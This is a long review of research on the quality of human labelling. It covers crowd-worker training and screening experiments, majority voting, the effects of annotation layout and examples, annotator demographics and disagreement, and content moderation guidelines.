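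Several officials said poll workers were hard to train because of their age, and more than half of American poll workers in 2024 were over 61. However, Gomen and colleagues didn't measure performance by age, and some of the mistakes they describe had causes that a county or vendor could fix. At one polling place, workers trying to close the polls switched a machine off instead, because the two buttons were next to each other. At another, an experienced manager pressed "cancel" on an unfamiliar message to let a voter through, and the day's numbers were one short. The office has since added that message to its instructions.

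## How much do training and instructions improve crowd workers' labels?

In the most informative experiment, a short practice exercise with feedback raised crowd workers' accuracy from about 67% to 73%. The same exercise had no reliable average effect on students. Other studies report gains from training, but some of those gains come from screening out weak workers rather than from teaching.

Crowdsourcing is well suited to testing training because researchers can randomly assign hundreds of workers to different versions of a task, which few election offices could do. Workers in the experiments below labelled items from scratch rather than checking a machine's labels, so the results apply only indirectly to people who review automated decisions.

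### How a crowd task controls quality

On a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a researcher posts small paid tasks and anonymous workers choose which ones to do. The instructions define the labels and usually give a few examples. A qualification test can keep out workers who do badly, and practice items with feedback can show the others what the researcher wants.

Qualification tests can be very strict. For *RiskCueBench* (2026), a collection of videos for testing AI models, researchers had Mechanical Turk workers label 50 videos that experts had already labelled. They kept only workers who matched the experts on more than 98% of category labels, which left seven people. If each video had one such label, workers had to get all 50 right, and someone who is right 98% of the time would fail about 64% of the time.

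Once the work starts, researchers can mix in items with known answers or check some labels themselves. *MultiWorldBench* (2026) gave each annotator 30 practice items and went through the mistakes with them. It then inspected a random 20% of every batch, and if more than 10% of those labels were wrong, a different annotator redid the whole batch. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), people chose between AI answers, so there was usually no right choice to check against. The researchers instead used attention tests, which made up 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase, and removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks.

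Several workers can label the same item, with the final label usually decided by majority vote. Beck cites work showing that extra labels for the same item are worth the money when workers are inaccurate, but that labeling more items once each is more efficient when workers are accurate. Training could therefore recover part of its cost by reducing the number of labels each item needs.

### Screening, training and bonuses

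Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015) compared many of these methods on Mechanical Turk in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*. They tested 34 combinations of task and method. For each combination, 40 workers labelled 50 items each, which produced 68,000 labels in total.

Their first experiment had three tasks. Workers estimated how many people were in a photo, rated how positive or negative a tweet was, or picked out a word that a computer had inserted into a list of related words. Each task had five possible answers, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

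| Condition | What workers had to do before starting |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Reputation | Have done over 100 earlier tasks, with at least 95% approved |
| Aptitude screening | Answer 4 of 5 reading-comprehension questions correctly |
| Training | Study examples and rules for the task, then label 8 of 10 items correctly |
| Screening and training | Pass both tests |

Mitra and colleagues ran each condition with and without a bonus, which doubled the pay of workers whose labels closely matched the most common answers. They checked whether each label matched the most common answer (the crowd standard) and whether it matched an answer set in advance (the expert standard), such as the researchers' own count of the people in a photo.

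Screening and training both improved the labels, while bonuses made little difference except in the simplest baseline condition. This fits the wider evidence Beck reviews, in which higher pay increases the amount of work done but not its quality, and studies of performance bonuses have mixed results.

On the harder tasks, workers in the control groups were right 55–80% of the time, while screened or trained workers were right 65–90% of the time. That suggests a gain of roughly 10 percentage points, although these ranges cover several tasks and methods. The table shows the largest standard deviation in accuracy across the ten conditions, in percentage points, that is consistent with the published test statistics.

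| Task | Crowd standard | Expert standard |
|---|---|---|
| Counting people | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Rating tweets | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Finding the inserted word | 3.4 | 2.8 |

The choice of method made more difference when labels were judged by the crowd standard, especially for counting people. Workers who have studied the same rules tend to give the same answers, which raises their scores under that standard even when the shared answer is wrong.

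The statistical tests also treat a worker's 50 labels as if they came from 50 different people. If labels from the same worker had a correlation of just 0.05, the test statistics would be about 3.5 times too large, other things being equal. The differences in counting people would then no longer be significant by the expert standard, but the differences in rating tweets still would be.

A second experiment asked workers to judge the credibility of tweets about news events, with three librarians as the experts. Everyone in it had passed both the reading test and the training, so it can't show whether either helped. It compared four ways of getting more out of these workers:

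- a bonus for matching the majority;
- a bonus based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that also asks workers to predict other people's answers and favours answers that are more common than people expect;
- a competition for the most plausible answer and reason;
- a second round in which workers picked the best of the earlier answers.

Mitra and colleagues found no significant difference between the four methods when judged by the expert standard. The bonus for matching the majority did best by the crowd standard, which is unsurprising because it paid workers for the same agreement that standard measured. The crowd's ratings correlated with the librarians' at only 0.40 to 0.45.

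### Selecting workers or teaching them

Mitra and colleagues conclude that "person-oriented" strategies work better than "process-oriented" ones such as the Bayesian Truth Serum. But the person-oriented category includes both a training exercise and a reading test, which screens workers without teaching them the task. The training condition also screened workers, because those who got fewer than eight of the ten items right couldn't continue.

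A test like this can raise average accuracy considerably without any learning. Suppose half of the workers who apply are right 65% of the time and half are right 85% of the time, for an average of 75%. About 26% of the weaker group and 82% of the stronger group would get at least eight of ten items right. Those who pass would have an average accuracy of about 80%, five points above the average for all applicants, even if nobody had read the lesson.

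A researcher who only needs good labels may not care whether the gain comes from training workers or from screening out those who fail a test. An election office with a fixed team of temporary workers can't turn most of them away, so it needs to know how much the training itself would help. Screening may also leave a platform short of workers if too many fail, and workers could now use a chatbot to pass a reading test. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* removed some annotators partly on suspicion that they had used AI tools to write their responses.

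To isolate teaching, an experimenter has to keep everyone in the training group, including those who do badly in practice.

### A codebook or seven practice posts

Budak, Garrett and Sude (2021), in *Better Crowdcoding*, tested how a codebook and a training exercise affected people's judgments of whether online posts were civil. They ran the same experiment with 217 students and 677 Mechanical Turk workers. Everyone labelled 30 posts, half of them uncivil, and saw a one-sentence description of each label. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive the codebook, the training exercise, both or neither.

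The codebook, a 572-word job aid, contained definitions, examples and common mistakes. A short version stayed on the screen while participants worked. In the training exercise, which had no pass mark, participants labelled seven posts and learned after each one whether they were right and why. The training group had 167 crowd workers, almost exactly a quarter of the total, so the extra work doesn't seem to have driven many people away.

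The next table shows how much each kind of help multiplied the odds of a correct label. For a worker who gets 67% of labels right, an odds ratio of 1.33 raises accuracy to about 73%, and one of 1.18 raises it to about 71%.

| Added to the short descriptions | Crowd workers, all posts | Students, uncivil posts | Students, civil posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook | 1.18 | no reliable gain | 0.70 |
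| Training | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.63 |
| Both | 1.37 | 1.31 | 0.58 |

Budak and colleagues conclude that training improves crowd workers' labels. A codebook alone also gave workers a small but statistically significant gain, though it added almost nothing for those who also had the training. The paper's conclusion that codebooks don't help is therefore too strong. Beck mentions a 2006 study in which guidelines improved label quality, but its annotators were experts, who may be more willing to read guidelines.

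Among students, neither form of help reliably changed overall accuracy. Training raised their odds of catching an uncivil post by a factor of 1.33, but it also raised their odds of wrongly flagging a civil one by a factor of about 1.6. Students could produce this pattern just by lowering their threshold for calling a post uncivil, so there is no sign that they became better at telling uncivil posts from civil ones.

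Crowd workers' thresholds moved the same way. That shift alone could explain their six-point gain only if untrained workers had caught about 41% of the uncivil posts and accepted 93% of the civil ones. Five of the seven practice posts were uncivil, which may have encouraged people to flag more. But the codebook also made people flag more, so the mix of practice posts can't be the only cause of the shift.

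On a real website, where most posts are civil, this kind of training could make students less accurate overall. Suppose untrained students judge 68% of both kinds of post correctly. With the odds ratios above, training would raise their accuracy to 74% for uncivil posts but lower it to 57% for civil ones. If 10% of posts were uncivil, their overall accuracy would fall from 68% to 59%.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the labels of four undergraduates. One of the researchers had trained them on the same codebook, and they settled their differences by discussion. The training therefore taught participants to apply this team's definition of civility, but it barely changed how much they agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 among untrained crowd workers and 0.38 among trained ones, and it was 0.25 among both untrained and trained student participants.

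### One trained worker or three untrained ones

Instead of training a worker, a researcher could pay two more to label the same item. If three untrained workers are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right on 42% of items and exactly two are right on another 42%. With $p$ as each worker's accuracy, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.422 + 0.422 \approx 0.84$$

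A trained worker would have to be right 84% of the time to match them. That is a nine-point improvement, more than Budak and colleagues found from their exercise.

But workers don't make mistakes independently. Some posts mislead nearly everyone, for example because an insult depends on a reference few people know. Suppose every worker mislabels the same 20% of items and labels 93.75% of the rest correctly. Each worker is still 75% accurate overall, but voting now helps much less.

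| Workers per item | Independent mistakes | 20% of items fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 79% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% |

Untrained workers can't exceed 80% accuracy, however many of them vote, but a single trained worker who has learned to recognise half of the misleading items could reach about 84%.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a useful way to think about this. They divide the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, $\beta_j$, the annotator's lasting tendencies, $\rho_i$, and passing influences such as tiredness, $\sigma_{ijt}$:

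$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Adding workers averages out temporary influences on their labels, and also individual tendencies if these differ from worker to worker. It doesn't reduce $\beta_j$, the effect of the item itself, because every worker labels the same item. For example, a reader of the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" has to decide whether the bird or the cage can talk. If most people would misread a sentence, adding workers won't help, but an instruction about that kind of sentence might.

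Ambiguous instructions can also lead annotators to make the same mistakes. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that annotators misread some guidelines in systematic ways, but it doesn't test clearer wording.

Budak and colleagues simulated voting by repeatedly drawing groups of workers from their experiment. With three trained workers per post, the majority was right 77% of the time. Untrained workers did best in groups of five, but still stayed below 75%. With 31 workers, the majority was no more accurate than one untrained worker. If the workers' mistakes had been independent, it would have been right about 97% of the time.

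Majority votes can become less accurate as groups grow if most workers are wrong about some items. For example, if workers are right 85% of the time on two-thirds of the posts and 30% of the time on the rest, one worker averages 67% and a group of five scores 70%. A group of 31 falls back to 67%, because it gets nearly all of the easy posts right and nearly all of the others wrong. The trained crowd workers' majority votes didn't become less accurate in larger groups, which suggests that training had corrected some of these common mistakes.

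The simulation also estimated that three trained workers per post would need about 2.6 hours in total to label the 30 posts, which would cost $39 at the assumed wage of $15 an hour. Giving them the codebook as well raised the total to four hours and about $60 without improving accuracy. If a few workers did most of the labelling, as often happens on Mechanical Turk, the cost with training fell to about $25 because fewer people had to do the training exercise.

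Training workers without a codebook was the best choice for almost any budget. Skipping training was better only for a researcher who valued an extra percentage point of accuracy at about $1. For one who valued that point at $50, the best choice was to train the workers and collect 25 labels per post. These figures are for 30 posts. On a larger job, the cost of training each worker would be spread over many more labels.

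Crowd workers can agree closely with an expert. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. A researcher could therefore save money by sending only the disputed items to a trained person, but would miss a few unanimous mistakes.

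### The same instructions on a different screen

Labels can change even when the training and definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same tutorial, with definitions and examples, and could look up the definitions at any time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task, and three people labelled each tweet in each version.

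| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

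Workers who checked all their tweets for hate speech before answering a second question about them applied the hate speech label a quarter more often than workers who saw both questions on one screen. People may tick one box and move on when both are in front of them, or seeing the two labels together may make them distinguish more sharply between them. Kern and colleagues can't tell which, partly because the hate speech box always came first. They also suspect that people got tired from going through the same tweets twice.

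The majority labels from different versions often disagreed, with alphas of 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Some of this disagreement would have occurred even with the same layout, because a new group of three people will often reach a different majority. The study didn't run the same version twice, so it can't show how much of the disagreement came from the layout.

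Kern and colleagues then trained a separate copy of BERT, a small language model by current standards, on the labels from each version. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on tweets that people gave a particular label, such as hate speech, and its accuracy on tweets that they didn't. On labels from all five versions, the models scored between 77.2% and 80.2% for offensive language and between 68.1% and 70.4% for hate speech. The one-screen version produced the worst model for offensive language. No version was best for everything, and models did no better on labels from the version used to train them.

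A difference of two or three points is modest, but a screen's layout is very easy to change. The order of items can matter too. In an experiment that Beck describes, people were less likely to label a tweet as hateful if the previous one was more hateful, so it makes sense to show items in random order. A fair test of training should use the same screens and the same ordering rule for both groups.

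None of this shows which version produced the most accurate labels, because there was no answer key for hate speech. People from different backgrounds can also disagree about what counts as hateful, whatever the layout.

### Examples that narrow the answers

Examples make instructions easier to follow, but workers may copy them too closely. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets for testing language models. For most of them, crowd workers wrote questions after seeing about eight examples on average. In a typical dataset, 73% of the examples shared the same wording pattern, and so did about 60% of the workers' questions.

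Workers sometimes exaggerated the pattern. In the QUOREF dataset, 36% of the examples in the instructions asked for a name, as in "What is the name…", but nearly 60% of the workers' questions did. The pattern may arise because some subjects lend themselves to one kind of question, so Parmar and colleagues also ran a small experiment. Graduate students wrote questions from the instructions for two of the datasets, with and without the examples.

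| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about duration that used "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| QUOREF questions that used "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |
| Different wording patterns, duration questions | 4 | 10 |
| Different wording patterns, QUOREF questions | 5 | 9 |

Only ten people took part, and they wrote questions rather than judging anyone's work. The effect is large, but it doesn't directly show how examples affect people who check labels or signatures. The equivalent risk for a checker is looking only for the kinds of error in the examples. For instance, if every forged signature in a manual has a shaky line, a checker may pass a smooth forgery.

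People also need the examples to understand a difficult rule, so removing them isn't an obvious solution. Parmar and colleagues suggest using a wider variety of examples, or giving each worker a different random selection from a growing pool. More examples alone may not be enough, because workers exaggerated the pattern even in some datasets that had relatively many.

### Training studies from 2025 and 2026

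Survey researchers now advise AI companies and academics on how to collect labels. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course given at the conference of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) describe a common practice in which annotators get a PDF and start work immediately. They recommend that annotators first pass a test on items with known answers, report unclear instructions early and work from instructions that improve over time. The advice is plausible, but the course slides cite no experiment that tested it.

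Recent projects that follow similar advice report improvement, but they had no comparison group to show what caused it. In *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), annotators looked for contradictions between peer reviews of scientific papers. They practised in several rounds and received feedback based on experts' answers. From the third round on, most of them correctly identified and rated at least 70% of the contradictions that experts had found. The researchers were also rewriting the guidelines during this period, so practice, feedback and clearer rules could each have helped. The score also covers only contradictions that experts found, so it gives little information about how many false ones the annotators reported.

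In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), graduate students divided citizens' comments into separate arguments. After a meeting about the task, the average difference between their divisions fell from 0.10 to 0.08 on a scale where 0 means identical. The researchers say the meeting "greatly helped", but the change is small, and practice alone might have produced it.

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, measured change more carefully. They trained 25 people to recognise 20 techniques of social influence in dialogues written by an AI system. The group included psychologists and communication experts as well as teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, then the first 30 again.

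Agreement on the techniques hardly changed: alpha was 0.319 the first time and 0.327 the second. People got faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6, and felt significantly more competent and confident. Experts also wrote down more of the speakers' intentions, reactions and likely consequences, while non-experts wrote down about as many as before. There was no answer key, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra observations were correct. Everyone had the initial training, so the study measures the effect of practice after it. It gives little reason to think that practice without feedback makes lay reviewers more consistent.

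These studies therefore don't change the civility experiment's estimate of a gain of around six points for crowd workers. Some tasks may need no training. In *Why They Link* (2026), untrained Mechanical Turk workers labelled people's reasons for including links in social media posts. Their labels matched the researchers' with a kappa of 0.79, even though the workers agreed only fairly well with one another. Before designing any training, a researcher can check whether a task needs it by labelling a small sample herself and comparing her labels with the crowd's.

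## How much do crowd workers' demographics change their labels?

Crowd workers' age, race, education and politics are all linked to the labels they give, but these traits are little help in predicting an individual worker's labels. The links also vary by task. In most of the studies below, workers labelled things people had written or said rather than checking machine output, though in a few they rated answers or images from AI systems.

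### Four tasks and a representative sample

Pei and Jurgens gave each of their 1,484 participants one of four tasks: 262 rated how offensive Reddit comments were, 459 highlighted the answers to questions about a passage, 257 rewrote work emails to sound more polite, and 506 rated the politeness of the original and rewritten emails.

The table shows how groups differed on three of the tasks, after Pei and Jurgens adjusted for the other characteristics. Ratings ran from 1 to 5. The reading score, out of 100, measures how much the words a person highlighted overlap with the official answer.

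| Participants compared | Offensiveness | Politeness | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, against Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 | −9.2 |
| Hispanic, against Asian | −0.41 | +0.06 (not significant) | −14.9 |
| White, against Asian | −0.10 | +0.06 | −6.2 |
| Women, against men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 | −3.1 |
| Aged 50–54, against the youngest group | −0.14 | +0.31 | +11.6 |
| Aged 60–64, against the youngest group | +0.31 | +0.25 | +0.2 (not significant) |
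| Graduate degree, against high school | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.14 | +6.0 |

People with graduate degrees read more accurately and rated emails as less polite, but they judged offensiveness much like everyone else. Pei and Jurgens write that background mattered on all four tasks, but they report no comparison between groups for the rewriting task.

Training could in principle close the gaps in reading scores, because they are mostly gaps in accuracy. The gaps in offensiveness ratings aren't errors, and they may come from people using the rating scale differently rather than from differences of opinion. Black participants and those aged 60 to 64 gave higher ratings for both offensiveness and politeness, perhaps partly because they tend to choose higher numbers.

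Some of these differences are also less certain than they look. Like the tests by Mitra and colleagues, the analysis treats one person's 50 ratings as if they came from 50 people. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the test statistics for the two rating tasks would be about 2.4 times too large. After correcting for this, the gaps between Black and Asian participants on offensiveness and between men and women on politeness would no longer be significant, but the effects of education on politeness and reading would be. The reading results are less affected by this problem because each person answered only ten questions.

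Pei and Jurgens also compared their participants' offensiveness ratings with the scores in the original dataset. The correlation was 0.66 for White participants' average ratings and about 0.4 for those of Black and Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens take this as a sign that the original annotators were mostly White.

The number of raters in each group could explain the whole difference. Each comment had about nine ratings. In a sample that matches the US population, six or seven of those would come from White participants and about one from a Black participant, and a single rating is much noisier than an average of six or seven. Individuals agreed only weakly on this task (an alpha of 0.29), so even if every group saw the comments the same way, a single rating should correlate with the original scores at about 0.41 and an average of six or seven at about 0.65. A fair comparison would use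 the same number of raters from each group.

### Why some groups scored higher at reading

Pei and Jurgens point to graduates' extra reading at work, and also to unequal schooling and economic opportunity, which could explain the gaps between racial groups. Their model already adjusts for people's highest qualification, so differences in degrees alone can't explain these gaps, but differences in the quality of schooling could still matter.

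Familiarity with the material could also help explain why people in their early fifties did so well. The passages come from Wikipedia, and someone who already knows the subject can find an answer more easily. They are also less likely to be fooled by the questions that the passage doesn't answer, which made up 305 of the 1,000. But people over 60 have had even longer to acquire general knowledge, and they scored no better than the youngest group. Researchers could test the idea by asking people how much they know about each subject before they read the passage.

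The gaps may also come from differences in how much text people highlight. Pei and Jurgens examined a sample of imperfect answers and found that most people had located the right answer but highlighted too many words around it. If one group more often highlights a whole sentence, its scores will be lower even if its members understand the passage equally well. Telling people to highlight as few words as possible might then remove much of the gap.

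### Sentiment and the 4.9-point swing

For *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling* (2022), Ding, You and colleagues asked more than 1,000 US crowd workers to rate how positive or negative the speakers in short YouTube clips were, from −3 to +3. They kept the ratings of 886 workers. Ratings rose by only 0.0045 points per year of a worker's age, or 0.18 points over 40 years. Gender made a difference of about 0.07 points. These are differences in interpretation, unlike the extra mistakes older polling clerks made when matching faces.

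The study's best-known result, a 4.9-point difference in one AI model's score, sounds much bigger. Ding and colleagues tested models trained on the clips' original labels, checking how often they agreed with the new workers about whether a clip was positive or negative. They used an optimisation program to find the mixes of ages and genders whose ratings were closest to and furthest from the original labels. One model, MulT, scored 77.8% against the closest mix and 72.9% against the furthest.

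Nobody is likely to recruit either of these mixes by accident. When Ding and colleagues weighted the workers to match the US population, MulT scored 77.0%, less than a point below its best result. One of the other two models they tested did not fall, and the other fell by 1.2 points.

Part of the 4.9 points may also be noise. Each version of a clip had about 13 ratings, and only about two came from workers over 40. The program divided those workers further by age band and gender. A mix that gives such small groups a lot of weight depends on one or two people's opinions of each clip, and any model will look worse when compared with labels that erratic.

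Replacing the whole crowd could matter more than changing its age and gender mix. The model MAG-XLNet scored 86.1% against the original labels but only 76.6% against the new workers' labels, even with the mix that matched the original labels best. That 9.5-point drop is about twice the change from varying the age and gender mix, though another model, MulT, lost only 1.3 points. Training may explain part of MAG-XLNet's drop, since the original annotators had training videos and the new ones read a few bullet points. But the people and the number of ratings per clip also changed, and a model usually does best on labels like those it learned from.

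### Politics, personality and misogynistic tweets

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 US workers on Mechanical Turk look for misogynistic hate speech in tweets. Each worker first marked 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then labelled another 15 using five categories of hate speech, such as sexualised abuse, plus "not hate speech". "Accuracy" here means agreement with the labels of three of the researchers, one of them a specialist in anti-discrimination law.

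| | Left-leaning workers (39) | Right-leaning workers (47) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, hate speech or not | 70.3% | 62.6% |
| Accuracy, with five categories of hate speech | 68.7% | 53.6% |
| Share of tweets flagged, hate speech or not | 28.9% | 41.5% |
| Share of tweets flagged, with five categories | 45.4% | 68.1% |

Left-leaning workers matched the experts more often but flagged fewer tweets. The 23 centrist workers did about as badly as those on the right. Men and women didn't differ significantly in accuracy, although women flagged more tweets in the first round.

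The experts considered 50 of the 140 tweets hateful. If both groups saw that mix, the first-round figures imply that left-leaning workers caught about 49% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 18% of the others, while right-leaning workers caught about 56% and wrongly flagged 34%. That gives a $d'$, a measure of how well workers told hateful tweets from the rest, of roughly 0.9 for the left and 0.6 for the right. Both are poor, and much of the difference in accuracy comes from right-leaning workers flagging tweets more readily. A worker who called every tweet harmless would have scored 64%, slightly more than the average right-leaning worker.

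Workers' accuracy also correlated with their attitudes and personality. Workers tended to be less accurate if they scored high on benevolent sexism, a patronising kind of goodwill towards women (−0.47), and more accurate if they were agreeable (+0.46) or conscientious (+0.35). The strongest and most surprising correlation was that workers who placed more value on acting according to moral principles were much less accurate (−0.61). Hostile sexism, which ought to matter most for judging misogyny, had a correlation of only −0.17.

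Careless workers could produce much of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random will label tweets badly and score near the middle on every questionnaire, and so will seem less agreeable and less conscientious than most people. In the second round, five of the six options were kinds of hate speech, so a worker clicking at random would flag 83% of tweets. That fits the sharp rise in flagging between the rounds, although a list of categories may also encourage attentive workers to find more hate speech. Hettiachchi and colleagues used two attention checks and excluded nine workers who failed, but the checks may have missed other careless workers.

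The political gap in accuracy was wider in the second round, when workers had a definition and two example tweets for every category. More detailed instructions didn't visibly reduce the effect of politics. But everyone did the rounds in the same order, and the number of options changed along with the instructions, so the study doesn't show what effect the instructions had on their own.

### A real difference can still predict very little

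In Pei and Jurgens's study, Black participants' offensiveness ratings were 0.29 points higher than White participants', other things being equal. Suppose that figure is exactly right and individuals' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 points within each group. A randomly chosen Black participant would then have a higher average rating than a randomly chosen White participant about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. If one participant in eight were Black and the rest White, race would explain less than 4% of the variation in individuals' average ratings.

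Actual estimates are similar. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, analysed eight datasets in which people judged whether content was harmful, offensive or stereotyped. Their basic model splits the rating that person $i$ gives item $j$ into four parts:

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is how much higher or lower the rater tends to rate everything, $v_j$ is how severe the item is, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the remainder. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the variance of $u_i$ by an average of 5.25%. Adding the rater's cultural zone instead reduced it by 5.08%. Cultural zones group countries by their residents' answers to a worldwide survey of values.

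These are shares of the lasting differences between raters, not of all the variation in ratings. If lasting differences made up a fifth of that variation, for example, demographics would account for only about 1% of it. Like any share of variance, these shares also depend on who was in the sample.

But $u_i$ captures only a person's general strictness. If a group finds some items more harmful than other people do and other items less harmful, the differences can cancel out. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that without adequate cultural representation, about 10% of the items would pass as safe even though people from some cultural background consider them unsafe. So demographics can strongly affect the labels for particular items even if they explain little overall.

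Four of the eight datasets contain ratings of AI output. In one, 636 people in the UK and the US judged about 1,000 AI-generated images, with roughly 32 ratings per image. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes this dataset and compares groups defined by combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. The groups whose ratings agreed most were largely South Asian or White. Demographics also improved Saakyan and colleagues' predictions for two sets of chatbot conversation ratings.

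*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses ratings of AI-generated images by both trained experts and crowd workers from different demographic groups. Comparing the experts with the crowd workers would not by itself show whether training narrows the gaps between demographic groups' labels, because the two groups, like forensic examiners and laypeople, differ in more than their training.

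### Predicting a stranger's labels

A stricter test is whether a worker's demographics help a computer predict her labels. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on 147,297 labels from 2,614 US annotators. The labels covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. The offensiveness and politeness ratings came from Pei and Jurgens's dataset. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or her ID number.

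When the model had examples of an annotator's work, adding her demographics improved its predictions somewhat, but adding her ID number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the ID number alone. For annotators the model had no examples from, demographics barely improved its predictions over using the text alone.

Demographics seem to have helped with familiar annotators because they could identify individual people. If only one person in the data is an Asian woman aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree, that description identifies her. Orlikowski and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from people with a unique combination of characteristics, and that the improvement was small and inconsistent for people with common combinations.

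Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *You Are What You Annotate* how much individual habits affect labels. They gave language models a numerical profile of each annotator, learned from that annotator's other labels. In a dataset of sentiment ratings by 1,481 people, the profiles raised BERT's accuracy from 47% to 65%. For annotators the model hadn't seen before, they reduced its accuracy from 44% to 38%.

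Deng and colleagues also sorted these annotators into five clusters with similar labelling habits, and the typical demographics of the clusters differed. So people with similar backgrounds label somewhat alike, but they still differ a lot. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that an individual will behave like the average member of her group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) had already found that adding group information didn't significantly improve predictions of individuals' toxicity labels. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a study of workers in 50 countries, which found that ratings of hateful comments varied more between individuals than between countries.

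By contrast, *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025* (Sanghani, Azadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that demographic information generally improved its models' predictions on four labelling tasks. However, two of those tasks had only four annotators each, so age or nationality could easily identify an individual. The results for those two tasks therefore don't show that demographics would help predict the labels of new annotators.

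This makes age, race and education poor criteria for hiring reviewers. A short sample of each applicant's work should show far more about how they label.

### Should researchers keep the disagreement?

Pei and Jurgens don't regard disagreement on subjective tasks as error, and warn that a model will learn the views of whoever labelled its training data. A majority vote can remove a minority's view from the labels. If one worker in eight recognises a comment as an insult, most of a random panel of three will recognise it only about 4% of the time.

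The minority may also know something that the others don't. Sanghani and colleagues cite the argument that lived experience is a form of expertise. Someone who has heard a seemingly harmless phrase used as a slur has relevant knowledge, and a majority that has never heard it used that way is mistaken. Demographic data won't reliably show who has this knowledge, since people of the same race or age may have had very different experiences. Keeping every worker's label, instead of only the majority's, at least preserves the evidence that someone saw a problem.

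Some disagreement comes from prejudice. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe research by Sap and colleagues in which annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A dataset that preserves every view includes these too, so somebody has to decide how much weight they deserve, even if the annotators are demographically balanced.

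Disagreement is most worth keeping when researchers want to know what people think. Ballot reviewers have a narrower job, which is to apply the state's standard regardless of how suspicious they tend to be. If two reviewers reach different results because one is older or more conservative, they have treated voters unequally, even if both of their attitudes are reasonable.

In interviews with nine crowd workers, Hettiachchi and colleagues found that most put the task's instructions before their own opinions, partly because a requester could refuse to pay them. One said of the rules on hate speech, "Do I think it's always hate speech? No, but uh, you follow the rules." Another said he would follow the task's definition of hate speech if it gave one, and otherwise use his own. But a worker with long experience on the platform thought his own judgment was part of what requesters were paying for.

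Workers can also be instructed to set their opinions aside. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers decided whether statements on controversial topics were neutral or opinionated. Their labels were more consistent when they were told to answer as they thought most other workers would. This could be a good way to find out what the majority thinks, but it would work very poorly for finding slurs that only a few people recognise.

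The two positions conflict less if organisations seek out disagreement before they fix a rule. People with different experiences can identify cases that a draft would miss, and the final version can give those cases to every reviewer as examples. Reviewers will still need judgment where the rule is vague. An organisation could find out how much reviewers' opinions affect their decisions by asking separately whether an item offends them and whether it breaks the rule. If reviewers who are more easily offended also find more violations in the same items, their opinions are probably influencing how they apply the rule.

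## Do written rules make content moderation judgments more consistent?

Detailed written rules can make moderation judgments much more consistent. In one small experiment, agreement about hate speech, measured by kappa, was 0.15 among people given a short definition and 0.78 among those given full guidelines. The experiment didn't test whether the judgments were right, and platforms publish very little about how often their trained moderators are wrong.

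Facebook's software removes some posts automatically and sends others to human reviewers, who also handle reports from users, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online platforms. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of unpaid content in the EU, 81% of them automatically. Software made 99% of the removals for spam, but only 49% for hateful conduct and 11% for violence and incitement. People therefore still make many of the decisions that depend on context.

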